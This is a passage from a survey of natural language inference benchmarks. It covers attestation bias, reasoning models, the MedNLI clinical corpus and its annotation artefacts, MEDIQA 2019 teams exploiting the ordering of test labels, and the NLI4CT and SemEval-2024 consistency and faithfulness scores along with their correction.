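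Fine-tuning still lets a model with under a billion parameters compete. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, raising its SNLI score from 34.3%, which is chance level, to 91.6%. With further training on ANLI, it scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three ANLI rounds. RoBERTa had scored about three points higher on the first round, but 8 and 11 points lower on the two harder ones.

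Boufouss and colleagues also trained a version of the classifier that was given only lists of simple facts, such as "girl, has property, young", which other models had extracted from the sentences. The lists can't express the difference between "since 1953" and "in 1953", and they oversimplify comparisons and statements about what someone believes. Using only the lists lowered the score by 1.9 points on SNLI but by 9 to 14 on ANLI. The captions in SNLI evidently contain few such details that affect the label. The lists also keep most of the words that give the label away, so some of the 89.7% that this version scored on SNLI may come from those words.

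### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues, who had seven of these models exchange their written reasoning, also measured accuracy on the ChaosNLI pairs before and after the models reasoned. All seven were open models, most of them from 2025, including Qwen3-30B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

On the SNLI part, reasoning raised the scores of all seven models, from a range of 55% to 77% to a range of 75% to 78%. On the MultiNLI part, five of the seven got worse, and the final scores ranged from 61% to 69%. Seed-OSS-36B fell from 70.5% to 61.4%. On these disputed pairs, the reasoning models did about as well as RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model from 2019. They would surely score higher on the full corpora, where most pairs are less disputed.

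*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) suggests one reason why more reasoning might hurt. It compares formally valid inferences with those people accept in everyday life. In standard logics of obligation, for example, "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it", which sounds wrong to almost everyone. Reasoning models did well when formal validity matched everyday judgment, but they agreed with people much less often when the two differed. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step often did better on those inferences, even when both kinds of model were built from the same base model.

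MultiNLI's annotators labelled pairs by what a reader would naturally conclude, the loose standard that Manning defended in 2006. A model that has learned to look for strict proof will sometimes reject an inference that the annotators accepted. This could explain some of the lost accuracy on MultiNLI, though neither study tested this.

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) is more sceptical of all such scores, arguing that language models match people on test pairs that resemble their training pairs, but that their performance drops quickly on others, so they must depend more on recognising patterns than on reasoning. In one experiment Lappin cites, Aarne Talman and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on pairs they had corrupted into nonsense. The model still scored far too well on normal pairs, and it also scored too well when trained on normal pairs and tested on nonsense.

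The experiment counts heavily against BERT, but it is weaker evidence about prompted models. GPT-4o reached 91% on MultiNLI without being fine-tuned on that corpus for the test, and it also did well on HANS, where fine-tuned BERT fails. Lappin's evidence on prompted models comes from Llama-2 and Mistral, which were old by 2026. A better reason for caution is that GPT-4o's original training data may have included both corpora.

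### Accepting a hypothesis because it is familiar

A large language model may also answer "entailment" because the hypothesis is a fact familiar from its training text, even though the premise doesn't support it. McKenna and colleagues (2023) call this attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. It comes from the model's training text rather than from how annotators wrote the corpus. For example, a model trained on many statements that Google owns YouTube might judge that "Google criticised YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube".

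They tested for the bias on Levy/Holt, a corpus of short statements, in three steps:

1. They asked each model about the hypothesis alone. If the model judged it true, they counted it as attested.
2. They gave the model the full pair and recorded whether it predicted entailment.
3. They compared how often it predicted entailment for attested hypotheses and for the rest.

Even a model that reasoned perfectly could show this difference if the real entailments in the corpus happened to concern well-known facts. The researchers therefore replaced the premises at random, so that the hypotheses no longer followed and every prediction of entailment was an error. The models still made this error more often when the hypothesis was attested.

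This is good evidence that the models' memory affected their answers, but it is less clear that they failed to draw an inference. Some of the errors may come from a misunderstanding of the question. In everyday English, "Is it true, given this?" can mean "Is it true, and is it consistent with this?", and the answer to that is yes for any known fact that the premise doesn't contradict. The errors are just as bad in either case for someone who uses a model to check whether a document supports a claim.

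*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares attestation bias to the bias of a hypothesis-only model, since in both cases the hypothesis determines the answer. A hypothesis-only model learns its cues from the labelled pairs, so researchers can weaken them by filtering or reweighting those pairs. But attestation bias comes from the model's pretraining text, so no change to the NLI corpus will remove it.

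The 2024 study instead has the model write other factual versions of the pair, then combines its answers to all of them. If the question is whether buying a company entails owning it, the versions might describe several real purchases, so an answer that depends on one famous fact should count for less. Earlier researchers had tried replacing names with general types, such as "Google" with "company".

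The bias should matter little for SNLI, because its hypotheses describe unnamed people in photos, and a model can't have memorised "A man is sleeping" as a fact. ANLI is more vulnerable because many of its premises come from Wikipedia and its hypotheses often concern real people, places and dates.

### Numbers, negation and other languages

A model can score well across a whole corpus and still be weak in particular skills. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models on pairs that depend on numbers. Some were small models fine-tuned on NLI corpora, and others were large general models or models specialised in mathematics.

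The large models clearly beat the small ones only on arithmetic, not on comparing numbers or recognising different ways of writing the same number. Most models did fairly well when the answer was entailment but struggled with contradiction and neutral. A bias towards entailment, like BERT's on HANS, would produce the same pattern, so the good results on entailed pairs may owe little to numeracy. The study appeared in April 2025, and newer models may do better. But higher mathematics scores alone wouldn't show that they do, since Mahendra and colleagues found that skill in arithmetic didn't carry over to the other tasks.

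In *Evaluating Trustworthy Multilingual Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2026) tested six small instruction-trained models in six languages. They generated English pairs from templates with words such as "all", "some" and "no", then machine-translated them into Arabic, French, German, Hindi and Swahili. The premise and hypothesis could be in the same language or different ones, which gave 36 language combinations with 1,000 pairs each.

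Guessing would score 33.3%. In English, Fanar-9B (a model built mainly for Arabic) scored 65%, Phi-4 43%, Llama-3-8B about 30% and Gemma-7B 17%. When languages were mixed, Llama-3-8B scored between 29% and 33% in every combination.

Several of these results probably have little to do with inference. Gemma scored 17%, while a model that always gave the same label would score a third. The researchers counted any answer they couldn't match to a label as wrong, so badly formatted answers may account for part of the shortfall. Gemma's score also nearly doubled, to 33%, when the hypothesis was in Hindi instead of English. Phi-4 did worse on these simple templates than on ANLI's third round, where Perez and colleagues measured an F1 of 61.5 without giving it examples.

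Translation also adds uncertainty, since a small change to "all" or "not" can change the correct label. Abdaljalil and colleagues accept most of these limits and describe the test as a way to find where models fail, not as a measure of how well they reason.

Llama's nearly constant score suggests that it may have been giving one label regardless of the sentences. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested several small models on 42,000 prompts about negation that included no solved examples. Llama 3.1, a related model, gave the same label to nearly every input, as did Gemma 2, while Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 followed the task reliably.

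## Doctors' notes and the MedNLI corpus

Almost any adult can judge an SNLI pair, but some inferences take years of training. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, introduced MedNLI, a corpus of 14,049 pairs with premises from hospital notes and hypotheses written by clinicians. Because they followed SNLI's procedure closely, MedNLI is a good test of how well systems trained on photo captions handle specialist text. Researchers can also use it to check whether experts leave fewer clues to the label than crowd workers do.

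### How the clinicians wrote the pairs

MedNLI's premises come from MIMIC-III, a database of about two million notes on 38,597 intensive care patients, with identifying details masked. Romanov and Shivade couldn't use a crowdsourcing site, because strict rules protect patient data and the task requires medical knowledge. Clinicians on the team thought the Past Medical History section of a note supported the most inferences, so the researchers drew sentences at random from those sections.

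As in SNLI, the writer produced one sentence for each label. The instructions told clinicians to rely on the premise, their medical knowledge and common sense, and gave these examples for the premise "Patient has type II diabetes":

- "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" is definitely true.
- "Patient has hypertension" might be true.
- "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" is definitely false.

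Both sentences in a MedNLI pair describe the same patient, as both sentences in an SNLI pair describe the same photo, but a medical history can cover years rather than a single moment. In one MedNLI pair, a patient in hospital grew short of breath and needed a breathing machine and then an oxygen mask. The hypothesis "The patient is on room air" is a contradiction only if it refers to the same days, since the patient may have recovered later.

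Two radiologists tested the procedure on 100 premises each. They discarded 16 premises that contained nothing to draw an inference from, which left 552 premise-hypothesis pairs, and each then labelled the pairs the other had written. Their kappa was 0.78, which with three equally common labels means they agreed on about 85% of the pairs. They mostly disagreed about whether a hypothesis was definitely true or only might be, because one would think of what is generally the case and the other of exceptions, such as a patient who was lying or pregnant.

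Two medical residents then joined them, and in six weeks the four clinicians covered 4,683 premises. The corpus has 11,232 training pairs, 1,395 development pairs and 1,422 test pairs. Nobody checked the labels, for lack of time and money, so every pair, even in the test set, has only the label its writer was asked to write for. If the pilot is typical, a second clinician would choose a different label for about one pair in seven.

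Some published labels look wrong. *Dr.Quad at MEDIQA 2019* (Bannihatti Kumar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019), a report on an entry in a later competition, gives an example with the premise "Patient has diabetes" and the hypothesis "The patient presented with a change in mental status and hyperglycemia". The gold label is entailment, but the team's model predicted neutral. The report attributes this to the model lacking the information that diabetes causes hyperglycemia (high blood sugar). However, diabetes doesn't imply a change in mental status, so neutral seems the better answer.

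*Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (Nam, Yoon and Jung, 2019) reprints a pair whose premise is that a patient denies having a headache, sinus tenderness, a runny nose or congestion. The hypothesis is that the patient has a history of difficulty swallowing. The gold label is contradiction, although the premise doesn't mention swallowing.

### What a reader has to know

Some pairs require little more than medical vocabulary. The premise "ALT, AST, and lactate were elevated as noted above" entails "patient has abnormal lfts". A reader who knows that ALT and AST are liver enzymes and that "lfts" are liver function tests can make this inference as easily as one from "dogs" to "animals".

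Other pairs require a judgement about a number. One premise describes a patient who has had type 1 diabetes for seven years, with six episodes of a dangerous complication and a last A1c of 13.3%. A1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and doctors often aim for about 7%. The hypothesis "The patient maintains strict glucose control" therefore contradicts the premise.

The hardest pairs require the reader to infer a diagnosis. In an example from Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, doctors treated a woman with magnesium sulphate, labetalol, hydralazine, betamethasone and bed rest, and the hypothesis is "The patient is pregnant". Magnesium sulphate can prevent seizures in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Labetalol and hydralazine lower blood pressure, and betamethasone helps the lungs of a baby who may be born early. Each drug has other uses,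 but a doctor who sees them together will think of pregnancy. The gold label is entailment, so the standard is what a competent doctor would conclude, not what strictly follows from the premise.

### Training on captions, testing on clinical notes

Romanov and Shivade tested three neural networks: InferSent, ESIM and one that adds up word vectors. They trained each on MedNLI alone, on SNLI alone, and on SNLI followed by MedNLI. The table gives average accuracy on the MedNLI test set over six runs.

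| System | MedNLI only | SNLI only | SNLI, then MedNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 70.2% | 48.4% | 72.0% |
| InferSent | 73.5% | 49.3% | 71.7% |
| ESIM | 73.1% | 50.3% | 70.6% |

The middle column shows direct transfer, or testing a model on a new domain without training it there. InferSent lost 24.2 points. Training on a single MultiNLI genre generally did no better, with losses between 21 and 29 points. The same kind of system had transferred between MultiNLI's own genres with almost no loss, so the mismatched test was a poor predictor of performance on specialist text.

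Training on a general corpus first helped little. SNLI has about 50 times as many training pairs as MedNLI, yet InferSent and ESIM did worse after training on both than after training on MedNLI alone. The best general source was MultiNLI's *Slate* articles, which raised InferSent's score by 0.9 points. ESIM lost accuracy with every source in this set-up, and gained at most 0.3 points in a more complicated one where the two corpora shared only part of the network. Romanov and Shivade nevertheless describe the gains as considerable for all three systems.

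Training word vectors on unlabeled clinical text helped more. InferSent gained 2.3 points when the researchers trained the vectors on MIMIC-III notes instead of web pages. It gained 3.1 points, reaching 76.6%, when they trained first on Wikipedia and then on the notes. Using a collection of research abstracts almost three times the size of the notes added only 0.6 points. Doctors' notes have their own abbreviations and clipped phrasing, which research abstracts mostly lack.

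The researchers also tried to supply medical knowledge directly from SNOMED-CT, a database that links clinical concepts such as lung consolidation and pneumonia. Moving the vectors of linked concepts closer together lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Using the number of links between two concepts to guide which words the network compared added at most 0.3 points, or about four test pairs. One likely reason is that few pairs contain directly linked concepts. Most inferences take several steps through the database, and a short path doesn't show whether one condition implies, causes or rules out another.

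### What the early systems got wrong

All the systems had most trouble with neutral pairs, which they confused with entailments, as the two radiologists had. Romanov and Shivade also sorted the errors by the kind of knowledge required:

| Difficulty | Premise | Hypothesis | Predicted | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab values | WBC 12, Hct 41. | WBC slightly elevated | Contradiction | Entailment |
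| Abbreviations | No CP or fevers. | Patient has no angina | Neutral | Entailment |
| Negation | Head CT was negative for bleed. | The patient has intracranial hemorrhage | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Medical knowledge | A mother's pubic joint separated, and doctors put her in traction (reworded). | She has orthopedic injuries | Neutral | Entailment |
| World knowledge | No known sick contacts | No recent travel | Entailment | Neutral |

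To label the first pair, a system must know that WBC is the white blood cell count and that 12 is slightly above the normal range. These systems could learn whether a value is normal only from training pairs containing the same number, and most numbers are rare among about 11,000 pairs. The systems labeled up to 75% of the pairs involving negation correctly, so negation was less of a problem than the table might suggest.

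Several later teams tried automatically expanding abbreviations, such as "CP" to "chest pain", before giving the sentences to the model, but this helped little. In tests by Nam and colleagues, it raised the score of BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on biomedical articles, from 79.0% to 80.0%, but slightly lowered the score of ordinary BERT. There is no complete dictionary of clinical abbreviations, and many abbreviations have more than one meaning.

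### Clues in the clinicians' hypotheses

Romanov and Shivade reported that a hypothesis-only model reached 61.9% on MedNLI. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, repeated the test and got 62.6%; guessing would score 33.3%. The same kind of classifier scores 67.0% on SNLI and about 54% on MultiNLI, so the four clinicians' hypotheses revealed the label more often than those of MultiNLI's crowd workers. On MedNLI, the hypothesis-only model also scored well above the roughly 50% that systems had reached with both sentences after training on SNLI's half a million examples about photographs.

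Herlihy and Rudinger ranked terms by mutual information and found patterns much like SNLI's. Entailed hypotheses use general terms such as "comorbidities" (other illnesses) and cautious ones such as "possible" and "high risk". Neutral hypotheses mention common conditions and habits, such as obesity and smoking. Contradictions contain phrases such as "normal vision" and "no history of cancer". Hypothesis length helps to predict the label in SNLI but not in MedNLI, where the median length is five words for each label.

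They then looked at the premises too, and tested for three writing habits using MeSH, a catalogue that arranges medical terms from general to specific:

| Habit | Example | Most common label | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym: replace a specific term with a general one | Clindamycin becomes "antibiotic" | Entailment (45.2%) | 59 |
| Probable cause: add a plausible explanation | Confusion, explained by a drug overdose | Neutral (57.8%) | 111 |
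| "Everything is fine": deny the problem or report good health | "Normal heart rhythm" | Contradiction (83.8%) | 875 |

The chi-square test compares the number of pairs with each label to the number expected if the habit had nothing to do with the label, which would be a third each:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With three labels, a value above 6 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so all three patterns are real. But chi-square also grows with the number of pairs, so a high value doesn't mean that a habit is common. The values in the table and the percentages together imply that at most about 930, 410 and 760 pairs fit the three habits, which is no more than 15% of the corpus in total. The classifier must therefore get many of its correct answers from other clues or from habits that these definitions miss.

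The habit of reporting good health resembles the SNLI workers' use of "sleeping", which contradicted almost any caption. MIMIC-III patients were in intensive care, so a normal finding contradicts many of their notes.

Herlihy and Rudinger also ran AFLite, which filters out pairs that simple classifiers predict too reliably. Their hypothesis-only model scored 0.63 on the full test set, 0.65 on the easy subset and 0.40 on the difficult one, where always giving the most common label would score 0.37. These scores imply that the difficult subset contains only about a tenth of the test pairs, or roughly 140. A three-point lead on so few pairs could easily be due to chance, so the filter seems to have removed nearly all the clues this model could use.

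The difficult subset could be useful for testing stronger systems, but the study doesn't show how they would perform on it. Herlihy and Rudinger tested only fastText, which pools the words of its input and can't compare two sentences. When they gave it both sentences, its score on the full test fell to 0.51 because the words of the premise mostly added noise.

### Why expertise didn't help

The clinicians knew far more about the subject than crowd workers would have, but they had the same task of quickly writing three sentences, one for each label. Herlihy and Rudinger suggest that people in any field use the same few ways of doing this, and that the examples in the instructions may reinforce them. The diabetes examples fit this explanation well, since the true sentence uses a general term, the possible one adds a common condition and the false one reports a normal finding. Herlihy and Rudinger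 also point out that busy experts have good reason to write inferences that are correct but trivial.

They propose three remedies. Researchers could give each writer different, randomly chosen words to work with, so that the instructions don't push everyone towards the same phrases. They could redesign the task so that experts have less to think up, and reward them for writing informative hypotheses. Or they could list inferences that matter for a particular medical use, and have experts choose the ones that are true, possible or false for each premise.

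The last proposal seems the most promising, because the same hypothesis could then appear with different labels. "The patient has an infection" would be true of one note and false of another, so its wording would reveal less about the label. Some clues would remain, since certain diagnoses are more common than others. Herlihy and Rudinger didn't test any of these ideas, and they doubt that writers can avoid such patterns entirely without creating new ones. They also mention updating a test to keep it hard as models improve, but say this may be difficult on a large scale in medicine, because experts would usually have to check the new pairs.

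### MEDIQA 2019 and the groups of three

MedNLI was the training set for one task in MEDIQA 2019, a competition on medical language. Ben Abacha, Shivade and Demner-Fushman (2019), in *Overview of the MEDIQA 2019 Shared Task on Textual Inference, Question Entailment*, report that 43 teams entered this task, 17 of which described their systems in papers and received an official rank. The test set had 405 new pairs. The winning team scored 98.0%, compared with 71.4% for the organisers' baseline, InferSent with clinical word vectors.

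Much of that improvement came from a flaw in the test. Each premise appeared three times, with one hypothesis for each label, so a system could use its answer to one pair to correct its answers to the other two. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *PANLP at MEDIQA 2019*, who came second, did it like this:

1. Have the model label the three pairs separately. If the labels are all different, keep them.
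2. Otherwise, give the contradiction label to the pair with the highest probability for it.
3. Of the other two pairs, label the one with the higher probability for neutral as neutral.
4. Label the last pair as entailment.

In one MedNLI group, the premise is that a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, has risen from 0.5 to 1.7. The three hypotheses are that the patient has elevated creatinine, normal creatinine, or elevated BUN (another kidney measure). Suppose a model labels both "elevated" hypotheses as entailments, but with lower confidence for BUN. The rule correctly changes the BUN label to neutral, although the model has learned nothing about BUN from the note.

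Wu, Song and colleagues (2019), who describe the winning system in *WTMED at MEDIQA 2019*, trained a small network to resolve conflicting labels and gave it the position of each pair within its group. It worked so much better than a rule like PANLP's that they looked for the reason, and found that the pairs were always in the same order: entailment, contradiction, neutral. Every group in the competition's test set followed this order, so a program that ignored the text and repeated those three labels 135 times would have scored 100%.

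At least five of the top eight teams used the groups, including the third-placed team, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019, *DoubleTransfer at MEDIQA 2019*). The table shows the scores these teams reported on the competition's test set.

| Rank | Team | Pairs labelled separately | One of each label per group | Order used as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WTMED | 87.2% | 94.8% | 98.0% |
| 2 | PANLP | 86.5% | 96.6% | not used |
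| 3 | DoubleTransfer | not reported | 93.8% | not used |
| 5 | Surf | not reported | 90.6% | not used |
| 8 | Dr.Quad | 79.6% | 85.5% | not used |

Only the Dr.Quad row compares the same system with and without the rule. WTMED and PANLP changed their models between submissions, so their rows combine the effects of the rule and the model changes. After the competition, Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison across 14 models and combinations of models. On average, requiring one of each label added 7.8 points, and using the order as well added 16.8.

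The final ranking is therefore a poor measure of which system was best at medical inference. WTMED's 87.2% would have placed it sixth. Ben Abacha and colleagues mention that some teams used properties of the dataset, but conclude that the results show the strength of the teams' language models and training methods. Wu and colleagues are more careful. They note that in real use a system would probably receive one pair at a time, and they analyse their errors without the group information.

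The clue comes from asking each writer for one sentence per label and then keeping the three pairs together. A hypothesis-only model can't detect this flaw, because no single hypothesis contains the clue. The organisers could have prevented it by shuffling the test set and using only one hypothesis from each group.

### Scores on separate pairs since 2019

When models labelled each pair separately, transformers beat InferSent by several points on the original MedNLI test set. Wu and colleagues scored 79.7% with BERT and 80.9% with BioBERT. Their best single model scored 83.3%, including 1.5 points from further training on MIMIC-III discharge summaries, and their best combination of models scored 84.0%.

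General corpora also became more useful as preparation for MedNLI. When Nam and colleagues trained BioBERT on SNLI and MultiNLI first, its MedNLI score rose from 79.0% to 82.6%. Ordinary BERT gained only half a point from the same sequence. A model may need to learn medical vocabulary before it can benefit from general inference training, though variation between training runs could explain part of the difference.

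Large language models have since passed these scores. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, a January 2026 study of 56 models, includes these results on MedNLI and translations of it:

| Model | English | Spanish | Zulu | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 87.3% | 63.2% | 31.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 85.7% | 62.8% | 37.7% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 86.2% | 78.8% | 56.8% | 35.1% |
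| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1% | 80.0% | 51.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 70.2% | 62.2% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 75.3% | 60.8% | 26.5% |

The large drop in Zulu and in Wolof, a West African language, isn't purely a failure of medical inference. Several of the Wolof scores are no better than guessing. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports 9.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku in Wolof, which probably means many of its answers weren't usable labels. Poor translations could also lower the scores.

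*HealMed* (August 2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 3 27B, an open model. With no solved examples in its prompt, the model scored 88.7% in English and 57.3% in Zulu. All the paper's MedNLI scores are multiples of 1/150, which suggests a sample of 150 pairs per language, so each score could be off by five points or more.

Scores near 89% may be close to the most that this test can measure. The two radiologists in the pilot agreed on about 85% of their pairs, so these models match the writer's label at least as often as another doctor probably would. Some of the remaining errors must be pairs like the one about diabetes, where the model's answer is better than the gold label. The English scores don't follow the models' general ability, since GPT-4o did worse than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. They may partly reflect how readily each model calls a likely conclusion an entailment. Several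 doctors would have to relabel the test pairs to find out how many of the remaining errors are real mistakes.

Researchers now also use clinical NLI models as tools. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses them to check that a reworded description of a patient keeps its meaning, before testing whether the new wording changes another model's diagnosis. A good MedNLI score doesn't guarantee that a model will do such checking well. *MedCite* (2025) compared automatic judges with medical experts on whether cited sources support medical statements. SciFive-MedNLI, a biomedical language model fine-tuned on MedNLI, agreed with the experts only weakly, with kappas of 0.26 and 0.19 on the two measures of citation quality. It was fine-tuned on single sentences from patients' notes, paired with hypotheses of about six words.

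## Clinical trial reports and tests with edited statements

MedNLI's premises are short extracts from patients' notes. To check a claim about a clinical trial, a reader usually has to find the relevant facts in a longer text and often has to do arithmetic with them. *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) introduced a corpus to test this, with 2,400 statements about 1,000 reports of breast cancer trials from the public register ClinicalTrials.gov. Of the statements, 1,700 are for training, 200 for development and 500 for testing.

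Each report has four sections: eligibility criteria (who may take part), interventions (the treatments), results, and adverse events (medical problems that patients had during the trial). The premise is one of these sections and runs from 5 to 500 tokens. About 60% of the statements concern a single trial. The rest compare a "primary" trial with a "secondary" one, so the system also needs the same section of the secondary trial's report. Half of the statements are entailments and half are contradictions, with no neutral label.

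Four specialists in cancer trials wrote the statements, and one of them did most of the writing. The writer first wrote a true statement and marked the facts that support it, then changed it into a false one of similar length and style. Three volunteers later relabelled 100 test statements and matched the gold label 85% of the time on average.

### What a trial report demands of a reader

An average premise contains about 22 facts, of which about 8 are relevant to the statement. Some statements require reading the whole section. For example, to confirm that a trial has no placebo group, a reader has to check every treatment group.

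About 62% of the test statements contain a number or a word such as "more" or "fewer". One is about heart problems in a group of patients, but the report lists each kind separately. The reader has to find the entries that concern the heart, add them up and compare the total with another figure. Other statements require converting units.

Judging some statements also requires medical knowledge. The drug trastuzumab has six brand names, and a statement may use a different name from the one in the report. In another case, a trial admits only patients who score below 2 on a World Health Organization scale of daily functioning. This rules out patients who spend more than half the day in bed or a chair, but a reader has to know the scale to see that.

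The first systems did badly. BioBERT and BioMegatron, both biomedical models, had the highest F1, at 0.644. The paper calls this macro F1, but its precision and recall figures show that it is the F1 for entailment alone. A program that always answered "entailment" would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the eight systems. Accuracy is easier to interpret here. RoBERTa had the highest, at 64.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

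BERT's accuracy was 60.6% when it saw only the statements and 55.0% when it also saw the reports. With 500 statements, 60.6% is too far above 50% to be only luck, although picking the best of several saved versions of the model probably raised it a little. This suggests that the statements' wording contains clues to the answers, though they seem weaker than MedNLI's. Jullien and colleagues concluded instead that the corpus has few artefacts, because the statement-only F1 of 0.626 was below that of always giving the same answer.

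The researchers also gave the models only the relevant facts, and the best F1 rose to just 0.667. They took this as evidence that the models' main difficulty was using the facts rather than finding them. But a program that always answers "entailment" also gets an F1 of 0.667, so these models may have learned too little of the task to benefit from being given the relevant facts.

### The edits to the "14 days" statement

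The best system in a 2023 competition on NLI4CT reached an F1 of 0.856. To find out whether such systems had understood the reports, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2024) ran a second competition, *SemEval-2024 Task 2*, with edited test statements. ChatGPT made most of the edits and people corrected them. As in the challenge sets for general NLI, the aim was to see how changing one thing in the pair affects a model's answer.

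The table shows the edits to one statement. The last column gives the answers of an imaginary model.

| Edit | Statement | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days. | Entailment | Entailment |
| Paraphrase | The primary clinical trial's intervention treatment plan has a duration of 14 days. | Entailment | Entailment |
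| Same quantity in other units | The primary trial intervention protocol lasts 2 weeks. | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Appended definition | A definition of "lacks energy", together with the original statement | Entailment | Entailment |
| Contradicting rewrite | The primary clinical trial intervention protocol spans an entire year. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Changed number | The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 3 hours. | Contradiction | Entailment |

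Consistency measures whether the model keeps its answer when the correct label stays the same. Faithfulness measures whether it changes its answer when the correct label changes. Let f(y) be the model's answer to the original statement and f(x) its answer to the edited one, with 1 for entailment and 0 for contradiction:

Consistency = (1/N) Σ (1 − |f(y) − f(x)|), over the N edits that keep the label

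Faithfulness = (1/N) Σ |f(y) − f(x)|, over the N edits that change the label of an original the model got right

The imaginary model predicted 1 for the original statement. For the three edits that keep the label it predicted 1, 0 and 1. Two of the three match its original prediction, so its consistency is 2/3, or 0.67. For the two edits that change the label it predicted 0 and 1. One of the two differs from its original prediction, so its faithfulness is 1/2, or 0.5.

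A model that answers "entailment" every time never changes its answer, so its consistency is 1 and its faithfulness is 0. A model that switched its answer after every edit would have the opposite scores. Consistency does not depend on whether an answer is right, so a model that wrongly rejects both the original statement and its paraphrase gets full credit.

The test set contains 5,000 edited statements made from 500 originals. The edits change the label from entailment to contradiction in 864 statements and keep it in the other 4,136. Some edits keep the label but change the meaning. When the original is already false, a rewrite that contradicts it is also labelled "contradiction" and counts towards consistency. There are 912 such statements, including those with changed numbers, and a model can give both versions the same label for different reasons.

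Some of the other edits are also questionable. The organisers' paraphrasing instructions for ChatGPT included an example in which a trial that "does not specify an age range" becomes one that accepts patients aged 30 to 60. The second claim follows from the first but isn't a paraphrase of it. Liu and Thoma (2024), in *FZI-WIM at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, found a statement in which 9 months had become 36 weeks, although 9 months is about 39 weeks. A model may therefore reject the edited statement because it converted the units correctly.

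The appended definitions cause a different problem. They are true but have nothing to do with the trial, and the organisers expected models to ignore them. Liu and Thoma's system labelled 80% of the paraphrases correctly but only 57% of the statements with definitions. One definition was that most tumours of a certain kind are benign. The system tended to answer "contradiction" because this wasn't in the report. With three labels, it could have answered "neutral", which would be reasonable for a statement that goes beyond the report.

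### The 2024 scores and their correction

Twenty-five teams described their systems in papers. The table lists six of these systems and gives two figures for consistency because the organisers later found a mistake in their scoring. The F1 is for the unedited statements.

| Team | Main model | F1 | Faithfulness | Consistency, first published | Consistency, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZI-WIM | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
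| Lisbon | Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Edinburgh | GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| NYCU-NLP | SOLAR 10.7B | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| iML | SciFive | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Concordia | BART | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

In an *Erratum*, the organisers explained that their code had compared each answer with the gold label instead of with the model's answer to the original statement. The first "consistency" scores therefore measured ordinary accuracy on the edits that keep the label. The correction greatly changes the scores of iML and Concordia. Concordia's model now has the highest consistency, apparently because it answered "entailment" to almost everything. Always answering "entailment" would also give its F1 of 0.66.

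The organisers reported that systems were better at faithfulness (0.72 on average) than at consistency (0.67), but the corrected consistency scores average 0.78. At least this conclusion no longer holds, although the *Erratum* says that the paper's overall conclusions are unchanged.

The published faithfulness scores seem to have a similar flaw. The formula counts an edit only if the model got the original statement right, so the number of edits counted should vary from model to model. But every faithfulness score in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Gema, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is a multiple of 1/864, so the scoring must have counted every edit that changes the label. One fine-tuned medical model, Meditron-7B, has a faithfulness of 0.956 but an F1 of only 0.198. With such a low F1, it must have rejected most of the true originals, so it can't have changed its answer 96%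 of the time. The score is evidently just the share of these edited statements that the model called contradictions.

A program that always answered "contradiction" would thus score 1 on both faithfulness as published and corrected consistency. Only its F1, which would be zero, would show that it ignored the text. GPT-4's 0.95, achieved without fine-tuning or solved examples, is more impressive because its F1 shows that it also accepted many true statements. Gema and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had memorised the test by giving it the first half of each statement to complete. It reproduced the rest in only about 3% of cases, though this doesn't rule out that it had seen the data.

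The same problem affects claims about how to improve faithfulness. Liu and Thoma trained Mixtral to write out its reasoning before answering, which raised faithfulness from 0.81 to 0.90 but left F1 at 0.79. They saw this as a major benefit of reasoning. However, accuracy on statements with appended definitions fell from 66% to 58%, while accuracy on contradicting rewrites of false statements rose from 76% to 84%, so the model may simply have become more likely to answer "contradiction".

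Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, raise this possibility about their own system. SOLAR, a general language model with extra mathematical training, scored 0.90 on faithfulness and 0.63 on F1 without solved examples. With two, its faithfulness fell to 0.83 but F1 rose to 0.71.

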